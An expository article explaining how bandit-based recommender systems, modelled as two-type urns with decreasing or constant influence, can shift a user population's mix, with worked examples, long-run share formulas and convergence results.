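# Preference shaping by multi-armed bandit recommenders: how like-or-dislike feedback can shift a population of users

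## How a recommender that learns from likes can change its users

A recommender system is software that chooses which few songs, articles, videos or products to show each user from a large stock. Most such systems learn from whether users like, skip, play or buy an item, and adjust what they show next. Preference shaping occurs when recommendations change what the population of users likes. It can be an accidental by-product of a system built only to collect likes, or it can be deliberate, as in advertising. Its reach is wide because recommended items now make up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on online platforms, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*.

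### A recommender as a multi-armed bandit

Suppose that each time a user opens an audio service's home page, the service suggests either a podcast or a music playlist, and the user presses thumbs up or thumbs down. Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) gives the example of a news website that shows each arriving reader one headline and records a 1 for a click and a 0 otherwise. The items on offer are called arms. In the audio service, podcasts are arm 1 and music is arm 2, and a like counts as 1 and a dislike as 0. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 is called a Bernoulli reward, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) treats the Bernoulli bandit as the canonical example of the field.

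The service gets feedback only on the item it shows. If it shows only podcasts, it collects no data on whether music would have done better. It therefore has to use some visits for exploration, which means showing an arm to measure how much users like it, and the rest for exploitation, which means showing the arm that has done best so far.

A recommender gives up some likes when it explores. The gaming platform Roblox uses a bandit to choose thumbnail images for millions of users. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated adding a poor thumbnail, with a success rate of 1%, to five established ones with rates between 5% and 9%. The simulated system made 100,000 choices in ten batches. It collected about 8,034 successes when it started from the common default assumption that a new thumbnail succeeds half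 the time, and about 8,798 when it started from an assumption tuned to the record of the best existing thumbnail.

Such losses are usually measured by regret, which is how much a policy loses compared with a policy that is given the like rates from the start. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes it as how much one regrets not knowing the best arm in advance. Suppose that 55% of the audience likes podcasts and 50% likes music. Over 1,000 visits, a policy given these rates shows podcasts every time and gets 550 likes on average. A policy that chooses by coin toss gets 525 on average, so its regret is 25 likes.

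The service often has some information about a visitor before it chooses, such as past listening, device or location. A bandit that uses this kind of side information is a contextual bandit, and its task is to find the best arm for each kind of user. Suppose the audience has two types of user, and write b_ij for the like rate, the probability that a user of type i likes arm j. Type-1 users like podcasts with probability b11 = 0.9 and music with b12 = 0.4, while type-2 users like podcasts with b21 = 0.2 and music with b22 = 0.6. In an evenly split audience, these rates average out to the 55% for podcasts and 50% for music above. A service that can see each visitor's type can show every user the favourite arm of their type and expect 750 likes in 1,000 visits, many more than it would get by showing everyone the same arm.

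Spotify runs a system similar to this toy service, but at large scale. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri et al., 2025) describes the system, which has set the balance between podcasts and music on the Spotify Home page since March 2025. It picks a mix of content for each user based on past listening, time of day, device and similar features. It records a 1 if the user plays anything from the page and a 0 if not, and 1.5% of the time it tries a mix to learn from the result.

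### What the standard model holds fixed

Classical bandit theory assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. For a recommender with two types of user, this means that each type's like rates stay constant and that the mix of arriving types does not depend on what the system has shown. These assumptions suit medical trials, the original application of bandits, because the drug a doctor gives one patient rarely changes how the next patient responds.

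Bandit algorithms that treat preferences as fixed are less suited to recommendation, where what users have already seen can change their ratings. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), paid online participants rated comics from five series. Two groups saw each series equally often but in a different order, and their average ratings of one series differed by 0.57 points on a nine-point scale, within a session of less than half an hour. Contextual bandits have more information about each user but share this problem. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, 2024) observes that typical learning algorithms treat that information as static and ignore how their own recommendations influence users.

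Suppose the four like rates stay fixed and only the audience changes. Let z be the fraction of the population that is type 1. The average like rate is then 0.9z + 0.2(1 − z) for podcasts and 0.4z + 0.6(1 − z) for music. The two are equal at z = 4/9 (about 0.44), and podcasts are the better single choice only when z is above that point. If z falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the average like rate is 41% for podcasts and 54% for music. A service that cannot see types and settled on podcasts at the start now shows the worse arm, and podcasts still look better in its old data because those data came from the earlier audience. If the service's own recommendations caused the fall, exploration has a second drawback, because each recommendation made to measure the audience also changes it.

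A service that can see types avoids this mistake, since the best arm for each type has not changed, but its like rate still depends on the mix of users. Showing everybody their favourite yields 0.9z + 0.6(1 − z) = 0.6 + 0.3z likes per visit, so the like rate climbs from 75% to 84% when the type-1 share z goes from 0.5 to 0.8. The rate rises because podcast fans are easier to please, although no type gets better recommendations. A system that maximises likes over the long run therefore gains by turning music fans into podcast fans or by driving music fans away. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue more generally that training for engagement creates an incentive to change users' preferences. They also note that a system can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable.

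Regret, the gap in likes between the ideal policy and the actual one, also becomes harder to interpret. If the ideal policy had run from the start, it would by now have a different audience. The gap therefore reflects both the quality of the choices and the make-up of the audience.

### Changed tastes, changed audience or better knowledge

Suppose podcasts received 40% of all likes in the audio service's log in January and 60% in December. At least three different sequences of events could have produced these figures.

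Users' tastes may have changed. For example, a commuter who never cared for podcasts may come to enjoy them after hearing one a day because the home page keeps offering them. Repetition can also make people like something less. Liu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that a user enjoys on the first visit but tires of as the same recommendation keeps appearing, an effect that psychologists call satiation. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) classify feedback loops by the part of the process that a system's decisions affect. They call the loop in which recommendations change users' tastes the individual feedback loop.

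Alternatively, the audience may have changed while each person's tastes stayed the same. Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling feedback loop and give the example of a voice assistant that understands native speakers better than non-native ones. Non-native speakers stop using it, so the company receives recordings only from native speakers, and the product can become even more tailored to them. In their simulation of a recommender, 1,000 users belonged to two groups whose average interest in an item was 0.7 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users who received no recommendation left, and each replacement joined a group with a probability equal to that group's current share of the platform. Over 10,000 steps, the less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89, although no individual's interest changed.

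De Pasquale and colleagues repeat the example with two much more similar groups. The groups start with 495 and 505 users, with a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation in one and 50% in the other, and the platform still ends up with the slightly keener group heavily over-represented. Both simulations make the strong assumptions that a user who gets no recommendation leaves at once and that newcomers resemble the existing users. They show that a shift in audience alone can produce a large apparent change in taste, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

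The service may also have merely discovered what its users already liked. A jazz lover joins, gets chart hits for a month because the service has no record of her, and then gets jazz. Her likes for jazz rise sharply, although her taste hasn't changed. Pagan and colleagues call this a feature feedback loop, since the recommendations change only the observed record of the user. In their simulation, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, but the error had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. A feedback loop can therefore also correct a bias, although the literature mostly studies harm.

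It is hard to tell from real figures whether a recommender has learned its users' tastes better or changed them. When Feijer and colleagues tested the Spotify bandit against an older method based on each user's previous 90 days of listening, the rate at which podcast suggestions led to a stream rose by 36.6%. They attributed the gain to a better match with context, since interest in podcasts varies with the hour and the day of the week. Better knowledge of existing tastes probably explains most of the gain, because Spotify's earlier data was weighted heavily towards music and left existing podcast listeners under-served. But a listener who took up podcasts because the page suggested one at a good moment would also raise the figure, and the bandit receives the same reward of 1 for a stream in either case.

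Ashton and Franklin describe the difficulty for any system that keeps relearning from its own results, and they add the possibility that the system has taught users to behave in ways that raise its score. The distinction matters to an operator who wants to stop a drift in the audience. The operator can try to keep dissatisfied users from leaving, but that won't address a change of taste, and better knowledge needs no remedy.

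### How the two-type problem arose

The research behind the two-type model began with platforms whose audience changes. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2019; first presented in 2018) considers platforms where satisfied users attract others like them. For example, a news site that publishes liberal articles tends to draw more liberal readers. In the model, the chance that the next user prefers a given arm grows with the number of likes that arm already has, and an exponent sets how strongly. The platform cannot see what type of user has arrived. It has the usual goal of collecting as many likes as possible, and a shift in the audience helps when it is towards people who like the best arm. With early bad luck, one standard algorithm may never get a single like from the best arm.

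*Contextual Bandits Evolving Over Finite Time* (Deshpande, Jain and Moharir, 2019) models a restaurant recommender that can observe each diner's type but is not given the probability that each type will like each restaurant. A like increases the share of diners who favour that restaurant, by an amount that shrinks over time, while a dislike leaves the mix unchanged. The goal is still to collect likes, but one of the paper's benchmark policies already steers the population. It finds the highest like rate that any type has for any restaurant, and shows that restaurant to everyone. This yields fewer likes at first but builds up the group that is easiest to please.

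*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) studies a system that deliberately steers its users. The system tries to make the type-1 share as large as possible, much as an advertiser would, and likes matter only for their effect on that share. Dislikes also have an effect, since a user who dislikes one arm moves the population towards the type that favours the other. This complicates the choice of arm, because promoting an item to users who dislike it shifts the population away from that item. The like rates of the audio service above come from one of the paper's simulations.

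Nadkarni and colleagues represent the population as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per type, and hold the four like rates constant. A change in the urn can represent a person whose taste has shifted or one visitor replacing another. The same equations describe both cases, so the model alone offers no way to tell them apart. What the system learns about users is represented separately, in its estimates of the like rates.

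The two-type case is small enough to work through by hand. From the four like rates (b11, b12, b21, b22), a reader can predict which way the population will drift under a given policy (a rule for which arm to show to each type). The reader can also find the shaping policy, which makes the type-1 share as large as possible, and compare the population it produces with the one that random recommendations would produce.

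## Setting up the model with two items and two types of user

Nadkarni and colleagues divide time into visits, with one user per visit. Every visit follows the same order:

1. A user arrives. The chance that this user is type 1 equals z, the type-1 share of the population.
2. The service sees which type the user is.
3. The service shows one of the two arms.
4. The user likes or dislikes it.
5. The reaction changes the population, and with it the odds for the next arrival.

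In the audio service, type-1 users are the podcast fans and type-2 users are the music fans. An urn of coloured balls represents the mix of users. If 5 of its 10 balls have the type-1 colour, then z = 0.5. A user's arrival works like drawing a ball at random, noting its colour and putting it back. Nadkarni and colleagues call the urn virtual because it is only a bookkeeping device.

The urn's current contents and the current visitor's type are enough to work out the odds of what comes next, regardless of how the urn reached that state. Mathematicians call such a process, in which someone also chooses an action at each step, a Markov decision process.

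### Like rates and policies

Four like rates describe how users react. They form a small table, or matrix, with one row per type of user and one column per arm:

| | Podcasts (arm 1) | Music (arm 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast fan (type 1) | b11 = 0.9 | b12 = 0.4 |
| Music fan (type 2) | b21 = 0.2 | b22 = 0.6 |

The model requires each type to like its own arm at least as much as the other, so b11 is the largest rate in the top row and b22 the largest in the bottom row. To "favour" an arm therefore means only to prefer it to the alternative. Nadkarni and colleagues also simulate the rates 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, where type-2 users like arm 1 almost as often as their favourite, arm 2. In another of their sets, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, type-2 users dislike arm 2 half the time.

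Two probabilities, (p, q), describe the service's policy. The service shows arm 1 to a type-1 user with probability p, and arm 2 to a type-2 user with probability q. The personalising policy, (1, 1), gives all users their favourite. The policy (1, 0) gives everyone podcasts, (0, 1) gives everyone music, and (0.5, 0.5) picks between them with equal probability at each visit. The policy (0, 0) gives all users the arm they like less, which can be useful to a service that wants to shift its audience. A service can keep p and q fixed, or change them from visit to visit as the mix of user types changes.

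A service that cannot tell the two types of user apart must show podcasts to both equally often, so p must equal 1 − q. It can still choose (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), but not (1, 1).

### Two ways to update the urn

Each reaction can be treated as a vote for one of the two types. A like is a vote for the type that favours the arm shown, and a dislike is a vote for the other type. For example, disliking a podcast is a vote for type 2, whichever type the user is.

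In the decreasing-influence model, the visitor's ball goes back into the urn along with one new ball in the colour of the vote. The urn grows by one ball per visit, so each new ball matters less than the one before.

In the constant-influence model, the number of balls never changes. If the vote matches the visitor's type, the urn stays as it is. If the visitor dislikes their favourite arm or likes the other one, the vote goes to the other type, and one ball of the visitor's type changes colour.

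The table lists the eight possible outcomes of a visit and the probability of each reaction, given the user's type and the arm the service shows.

| User | Arm shown | Reaction | Chance | Decreasing influence | Constant influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast fan | Podcasts | Like | 0.9 | Add a type-1 ball | No change |
| Podcast fan | Podcasts | Dislike | 0.1 | Add a type-2 ball | Type 1 becomes type 2 |
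| Podcast fan | Music | Like | 0.4 | Add a type-2 ball | Type 1 becomes type 2 |
| Podcast fan | Music | Dislike | 0.6 | Add a type-1 ball | No change |
| Music fan | Podcasts | Like | 0.2 | Add a type-1 ball | Type 2 becomes type 1 |
| Music fan | Podcasts | Dislike | 0.8 | Add a type-2 ball | No change |
| Music fan | Music | Like | 0.6 | Add a type-2 ball | No change |
| Music fan | Music | Dislike | 0.4 | Add a type-1 ball | Type 2 becomes type 1 |

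*Influencing Bandits* gives two conflicting versions of the constant-influence rule. The table uses the one from the paper's section on constant influence, which agrees with the paper's proofs. The version given where the paper first introduces the model is a misprint. It changes the ball's colour in the opposite direction, so a music fan who enjoyed a podcast would turn a podcast fan into a music fan.

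Under the personalising policy, the decreasing-influence urn is the same as the randomized play-the-winner rule for assigning patients to treatments, which Zhang, in *Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials*, credits to Wei and Durham (1978). The doctor draws a ball from an urn and gives the patient the treatment of that colour. The doctor then adds a ball of the same colour if the treatment succeeds, or one of the other colour if it fails.

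The rule was meant to spare patients the worse treatment. In a trial testing whether the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies, the researchers gave half the mothers a placebo. There were 60 infected infants among the 238 mothers on placebo, compared with 20 among the 239 on AZT. With the urn, more of the later mothers would probably have received the drug.

Drawing a ball in the trial determines the patient's treatment, but in the recommender model it determines only the type of user who arrives, and the service still has to choose an arm. Because of that choice, the model includes p, q and the two like rates for the less favoured arms, none of which appear in the clinical rule.

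Zhang also describes Zelen's (1969) earlier rule for clinical trials, in which the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. The constant-influence urn follows the same rule under the personalising policy if it holds a single ball.

### Six visits by hand

Suppose the audio service starts with five balls of each colour and picks an arm by coin toss, so that p = q = 0.5. The table shows one possible run of six visits, with both rules applied to the same visitors and reactions. The last two columns give the numbers of type-1 and type-2 balls and the type-1 share after each visit.

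| Visit | User | Arm shown | Reaction | Vote for | Decreasing influence | Constant influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 5 and 5 (0.50) | 5 and 5 (0.50) |
| 1 | Podcast fan | Podcasts | Like | Type 1 | 6 and 5 (0.55) | 5 and 5 (0.50) |
| 2 | Music fan | Podcasts | Dislike | Type 2 | 6 and 6 (0.50) | 5 and 5 (0.50) |
| 3 | Music fan | Music | Dislike | Type 1 | 7 and 6 (0.54) | 6 and 4 (0.60) |
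| 4 | Podcast fan | Music | Like | Type 2 | 7 and 7 (0.50) | 5 and 5 (0.50) |
| 5 | Music fan | Podcasts | Like | Type 1 | 8 and 7 (0.53) | 6 and 4 (0.60) |
| 6 | Podcast fan | Music | Dislike | Type 1 | 9 and 7 (0.56) | 6 and 4 (0.60) |

The two rules give different results from the first visit. A podcast fan likes a podcast, as happens nine times in ten. Under decreasing influence, the urn gains a type-1 ball, so the share of type-1 balls rises. Under constant influence, the urn doesn't change, because the visitor was already a podcast fan. The same holds whenever a user likes their favourite arm under constant influence.

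At the third visit, a music fan dislikes the music on offer. The decreasing-influence urn gains one type-1 ball and keeps all six type-2 balls. In the constant-influence urn, one of the five type-2 balls becomes a type-1 ball.

The steps also differ in size. A new type-1 ball in an urn of N balls raises the share by (1 − z)/(N + 1), and a new type-2 ball lowers it by z/(N + 1). The first visit therefore raised the share by about 0.045 and the sixth by 0.029. After a thousand visits, no reaction could move the share by more than 0.001. In the constant-influence urn of ten balls, every change is exactly 0.1, no matter how many visits came before.

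The seventh visitor will be a podcast fan with probability 9/16 under decreasing influence and 6/10 under constant influence. Suppose a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends a podcast fan if the number is below the type-1 share. A draw of 0.58 would then send a music fan to the service with decreasing influence and a podcast fan to the one with constant influence, and their histories would differ from that point. Because chance draws can change a service's history in this way, one run is weak evidence of what usually happens. Nadkarni and colleagues average their simulations of unknown like rates over 1,000 runs of 1,000 visits each.

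### When to use which urn

Nadkarni and colleagues give the review site Yelp as an example of decreasing influence. Diners' ratings of a restaurant affect who comes next, but a restaurant's average can change noticeably with its tenth review and hardly at all with its thousandth. On this reading, a ball is a review or some other lasting record of a reaction. Nobody has to change their mind. For example, a podcast fan who dislikes a podcast adds a ball for the other side but remains a podcast fan. Nadkarni and colleagues also cite evidence that repeated advertising has diminishing returns.

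The starting number of balls then measures how much history the platform already has. With 1,000 balls instead of 10, split evenly, the first visit in the table would have raised the share by about 0.0005. In the model, the effect of a visit shrinks as the platform's total number of reactions grows, not the user's own, so a newcomer's first visit to an old platform has as little effect as a regular user's hundredth.

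Their example of constant influence is a tracking poll that repeatedly questions the same panel. Each ball represents a panel member, and a member who changes sides has the same effect in the tenth year as in the first week. The inspiration was the voter model from probability theory, in which people on a network adopt their neighbours' opinions. Here, people respond to a recommender instead of to each other.

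A ball can also represent a place on the platform, which a podcast fan takes when a dissatisfied music fan leaves. In the urn, the replacement always belongs to the other type. This is a strong assumption, because on a real platform another music fan might well take the place.

The choice between decreasing and constant influence depends mainly on whether old reactions continue to count. Decreasing influence fits a site that ranks restaurants by all their reviews. If the same site showed only the latest hundred reviews, constant influence would probably be the better approximation, because new reviews would replace old ones.

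### What both urns assume about taste

In both models, each type of user has fixed like rates, and only the mix of users changes. A podcast fan likes nine podcasts in ten at the first visit and at the ten-thousandth. The average like rate across the audience still changes with the mix.

Fixed rates are most plausible when a ball represents a review or a newly arrived user. They are less plausible when a ball represents a person who switches type, because that person's tastes must change all at once. At the fifth visit in the table, a music fan happened to like one podcast. If the ball that changed colour is that listener, their chance of liking the next podcast jumps from 20% to 90%, and their chance of liking music drops from 60% to 40%. Real people presumably change more gradually. Models that follow one user's interest over time can represent gradual change, but their mathematics is more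 complicated.

The most questionable assumption is that a dislike of one arm counts as support for the other. Type 1 received four votes in the six visits, but two of them came from users who disliked music and had not been shown a podcast. With only two types, the model cannot represent a listener who gets fed up with both and leaves. Suppose that music fans were hard to please and liked music 20% of the time and podcasts 10% of the time. Showing them music would then produce a vote for podcasts at four visits out of five, although they like podcasts even less than music.

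An experiment on a social news site gives another reason for doubt. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik et al. randomly manipulated ratings to see how they affected later users. An initial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. After an initial negative rating, users tended to correct it. Earlier reactions do influence later ones, as the review-site story requires, but the effects of likes and dislikes were far from symmetric.

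The experiment doesn't settle how the urn should work, because it measured how ratings of an item affected later ratings of that same item. The urn model must also specify whether a bad rating for one item increases support for its rival. Muchnik et al. attribute the effect to a combination of changed opinions, higher turnout and a general tendency to upvote on the site, but an urn would record all of these as the same kind of ball.

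### Variants of the update rule

One response is to ignore dislikes. If only likes had added balls in the six visits, the decreasing-influence urn would have ended with seven type-1 balls and six type-2 balls, making the type-1 share 0.54 instead of 0.56.

Leaving out dislikes makes only a small difference in this short run, but it changes where the population ends up. Without dislikes, a podcast fan's visit under the personalising policy could add only type-1 balls, and a music fan's visit only type-2 balls. Podcast fans would increase faster because they like their favourite more often. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2008) analyses the clinical version of this urn, in which the share of the most successful colour tends to 1. With dislikes included, both types survive under the same policy.

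This line of research grew from two earlier models, both of which use only likes. In the model of Shah and colleagues, each arm's score is its starting popularity plus all the likes it has received. The chance that the next user favours an arm is its score raised to a power α, divided by the sum of all the arms' scores raised to the same power. If podcasts have a score of 20 and music has 10, the chance for podcasts is 2/3 when α = 1 (the ordinary urn), 4/5 when α = 2 and about 0.59 when α = 0.5, so a large α turns a small lead into a big one. Users in this model never like an arm they don't favour, so b12 and b21 are in effect zero, and no like can win over users who favour the other arm.

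Deshpande and colleagues allow such crossovers. A like at visit t adds δ/√t to the share of the type that favours the arm, and all the shares are then rescaled to sum to 1. The constant δ sets the step size and is 0.01 in their simulations. The amount added falls from 0.01 at the first visit to 0.001 at the hundredth and 0.0001 at the ten-thousandth. In an urn that starts with ten balls, the corresponding figures are about 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0001. The urn gives early reactions much more weight relative to later ones, so early mistakes do more harm.

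Nadkarni and colleagues suggest other ways to tune their two rules. In the decreasing-influence model, each visit could add K balls instead of one. If all K have the colour of the vote, only the ratio of the starting number of balls to K affects how far a vote moves the share. Adding five balls at a time to an urn of ten therefore has the same effect on the share as adding one at a time to an urn of two. With either setting, the first like in the table would have raised the share from 0.50 to 0.67.

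The K balls can also be a mixture, with m of one colour and K − m of the other, so that dislikes can have a weaker effect than likes. For example, a like might add five balls of one colour, while a dislike adds three for the other type and two for the type whose arm the user rejected.

The constant-influence model could be refined so that a ball that would have changed colour does so only with some probability β, which is sensible if most people are unaffected by a single bad suggestion. With β = 0.1, the mix of colours in the ten-ball urn changes as slowly, on average, as in an urn of 100 balls. But each change still shifts the proportion of each colour by 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the larger urn, so a single run is much more erratic.

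## Predicting where the population goes under a fixed policy

When a service keeps its policy fixed, both urns move towards the same mix of users. The four like rates and the policy (p, q) determine that mix through two switching rates, d1 and d2.

### Switching rates and the long-run share

The rate d1 is the chance that a podcast fan's visit produces a vote for type 2. This can happen in two ways. With probability p the service shows a podcast, which the fan dislikes with probability 1 − b11. With probability 1 − p it shows music, which the fan likes with probability b12. The rate d2 is the chance that a music fan's visit produces a vote for type 1, and the same reasoning applies:

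d1 = p(1 − b11) + (1 − p)b12

d2 = q(1 − b22) + (1 − q)b21

These rates describe balls switching colour only under constant influence. Under decreasing influence, d1 is the chance that a podcast fan's visit adds a type-2 ball.

The personalising policy sets p and q to 1, which removes the second half of each formula. Each switching rate is then the chance that users dislike their own favourite. With like rates of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, d1 is 0.1 and d2 is 0.4.

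Consider 100 visits from an audience split evenly between the two types. About 5 of the 50 podcast fans dislike their podcast and vote for type 2, while about 20 of the 50 music fans dislike their music and vote for type 1. The population moves towards type 1. As it does, there are more podcast fans to disappoint and fewer music fans. When podcast fans make up 80% of the audience, 8 of the 80 podcast fans and 8 of the 20 music fans cross over, and the two flows cancel. In general the flows cancel when z × d1 = (1 − z) × d2, which gives the long-run share:

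z = d2/(d1 + d2)

The growing urn balances at the same point, although likes add balls to it too. When 80% of the balls are type 1, 100 visits add 72 type-1 balls from podcast fans who like their podcast and 8 from music fans who dislike their music. Type 1 therefore makes up 80% of the new balls, and its share of the urn stays the same.

Away from the balance point, the expected change in the type-1 share at the next visit is

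- [d2 − (d1 + d2)z]/(N + 1) under decreasing influence, where N is the current number of balls;
- [d2 − (d1 + d2)z]/N0 under constant influence, where N0 is the fixed number of balls.

The numerator is positive when z is below the long-run share and negative when z is above it, so the population approaches that share from either side. If a service started with 95% podcast fans, their share would fall.

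Both models have the same long-run share because the two expressions differ only in the denominator, so rigidity slows the movement without changing its direction. Nadkarni and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, since one might expect a population that grows ever more rigid to stop before reaching that share.

### Why personalisation favours the type that is easier to please

The audio service only recommended each user's favourite, and this moved the audience to 80%, though nobody at the service had chosen that figure as a target. Random recommendations would also have moved the same audience, but only to about 55%.

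Under the personalising policy, the long-run ratio of podcast fans to music fans is d2 to d1, or 4 to 1 here. Music fans are four times as likely as podcast fans to dislike their favourite, so the flows between the two groups balance only when there are a quarter as many music fans. The other two like rates, b12 and b21, don't affect this ratio because the service never shows anyone the arm they like less.

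The long-run share depends on the ratio of the two dislike rates, so a small difference between two satisfied groups can matter as much as a large one. If podcast fans liked podcasts 99% of the time and music fans liked music 96% of the time, the dislike rates would be 1% and 4%, and the long-run share would again be 80%.

The same drift is welcome in clinical trials that use this urn, because it sends more patients to the better treatment. A recommender's operator could mistake the drift for an improvement, because it raises the overall like rate from 75% to 84%.

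The result holds even when a dislike has less effect than a like. In the five-ball variant, only three of the balls added after a dislike go to the other type. On average, 6% of the balls added by a podcast fan's visit are type 2, and 24% of the balls added by a music fan's visit are type 1. The ratio is still 4 to 1 and the long-run share is still 80%, though the urn approaches that share more slowly.

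The drift also depends on whether dislikes have the same effect in both groups. If a disliked podcast had four times the effect of a disliked playlist, the two flows would balance at 50% and the drift would disappear. Showing that a real service favours its more easily pleased users therefore requires measuring the effect of a dislike in each group, as well as the like rates.

### How fast the share moves

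Nadkarni and colleagues turn the expected change per visit into a differential equation, as if visits flowed continuously, and solve it. Write L for the long-run share, z0 for the starting share and N0 for the starting number of balls. After t visits the expected type-1 share is

- L + (z0 − L)(1 + t/N0)^−(d1 + d2) under decreasing influence;
- L + (z0 − L)exp(−t(d1 + d2)/N0) under constant influence.

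In both formulas the starting gap, z0 − L, shrinks by a factor that depends on the sum of the switching rates. Treating visits as continuous loses very little accuracy. *Mean and variance of balanced Pólya urns* (Janson, 2016) gives an exact formula for the mean of any urn that gains a fixed number of balls at each draw. For the audio service's growing urn, starting with 100 balls, the exact and continuous results differ by about 0.01 percentage points after 1,000 visits.

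The table follows the audio service under the personalising policy, starting from 50 balls of each colour.

| Visits | Expected type-1 share, decreasing influence | Expected type-1 share, constant influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| 1,000 | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| 10,000 | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| 100,000 | 79.1% | 80.0% |

The two populations shift at almost the same speed at first because their urns start at the same size. After 100 visits, the growing urn has doubled in size, so each new vote moves the share half as far as it did at the start.

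Under decreasing influence, closing half of the gap between 50% and 80% takes 300 visits, closing nine tenths takes 9,900, and closing 99% takes almost a million. Under constant influence, the same steps take about 140, 460 and 920 visits. Each further tenfold reduction of the gap takes another 460 visits in the urn of fixed size, but requires a hundredfold increase in the number of balls in the growing urn.

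All these figures are proportional to N0, so an established platform with 10,000 balls instead of 100 would need a hundred times as many visits to shift its population equally far.

The sum d1 + d2 affects the growing urn much more than the fixed one. In the example with like rates of 99% and 96% for the favourites, the sum is 0.05. The fixed urn of 100 balls would close nine tenths of the gap in about 4,600 visits, ten times as many as before. The growing urn would need about 10^22 visits, and would reach 53% after 1,000 visits and 61% after a million. For a well-liked service with decreasing influence, the long-run share indicates the direction of the audience's shift but is a poor forecast of its position within any realistic period.

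### Why a single run settles under decreasing influence

The formulas above describe the average over many hypothetical runs, but a real platform goes through only one. For the same four like rates, Nadkarni and colleagues plot the solution of the differential equation alongside one simulated run, the average of 10 runs and the average of 100. The single run can differ substantially from the predicted curve, while even the average of a few runs follows it closely. Averaging 10 independent runs cuts the typical deviation to about a third of a single run's, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth.

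For the growing urn that starts with 100 balls, Janson's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for the type-1 share in a single run after 1,000 visits. Most runs would therefore have a share between about 69% and 73%.

Nadkarni and colleagues also show that under decreasing influence every run ends up at the long-run share, apart from a set of runs with total probability zero. Their argument uses stochastic approximation, a method that Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951 for finding where an unknown function equals zero when each measurement of it is noisy. The first step is to write the update of the urn as

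new share = old share + step × (pull + noise)

The step is 1/(N0 + t + 1). The pull is d2 − (d1 + d2)z, which is the numerator of the expected change. The noise is the actual vote minus its expected value, and it has mean zero given any history.

Convergence then depends on the steps meeting two conditions. The first is that they add up to infinity, so the pull can move the population any distance, however slowly. If the steps shrank like 1/t², their sum would be finite, and the population could stall far from the long-run share.

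The second condition is that the squares of the steps have a finite sum, which limits the noise still to come. With 100 balls at the start, the total future noise has a standard deviation of at most about 5 percentage points. After 1,000 visits, this limit on the remaining noise is about 1.5 points, and it keeps falling towards zero.

A proof in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows how these conditions work together. Between 85% and 90%, for example, the pull is always downward and its total effect is unlimited, so it must eventually carry the share out at the bottom. Later on, too little noise remains to lift the share back through the range, so the run can visit the range only finitely often. The same reasoning rules out every range that does not contain 80%, so the run can settle only at 80%.

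The conditions do not hold for every model with shrinking influence. The analyses that Pemantle describes cover steps that shrink faster than 1/√t but no faster than 1/t. The steps in the restaurant model of Deshpande and colleagues shrink as 1/√t, which is just outside that range.

### When early luck decides the outcome

If users always like their favourite, so that b11 and b22 are both 1, both switching rates under the personalising policy are zero, and so is the pull at every share. Each visitor adds a ball of their own colour, so the growing urn is identical to the classic Pólya urn. The noise still dies out, so every run settles, but chance determines the share at which it settles.

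Outcomes can vary widely, even over three visits. If we start with one ball of each colour, the number of type-1 visitors is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three. The chance that all three are type 1 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The chance that the first two are type 1 and the third is type 2 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with two type-1 visitors have the same probability, so the chance of exactly two is 3 × 1/12 = 1/4. By symmetry, the chances of exactly one and of zero are also 1/4 each.

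The pattern continues, and in the long run every type-1 share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For other starting numbers, Pemantle gives the limit as a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. Its standard deviation is about 15 percentage points if the urn starts with five of each colour, and about 5 points if it starts with fifty of each. Economists call this kind of outcome lock-in.

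The expected share stays at 50% throughout, but that is of little use to an operator whose audience has settled at 70%. Under constant influence, the same like rates would keep the population at its starting mix, because no vote would ever change a ball's colour.

If only one type always likes its favourite, that type eventually takes over. For example, with b22 = 1 and b11 = 0.9, music fans (type 2) never vote for type 1, but podcast fans (type 1) sometimes vote for type 2, so the long-run share of podcast fans is zero. If both types sometimes dislike their favourite, however rarely, each type has a single long-run share of the growing urn, strictly between 0 and 1.

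Pemantle remarks that this surprises many people who have just got used to Pólya's urn. In one example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, and the urn still tends to an even split. The surprise seems reasonable, given how slowly the urn converges. The switching rates are each 1/1,001, so by the decreasing-influence formula the urn would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^150 to halve an initial imbalance.

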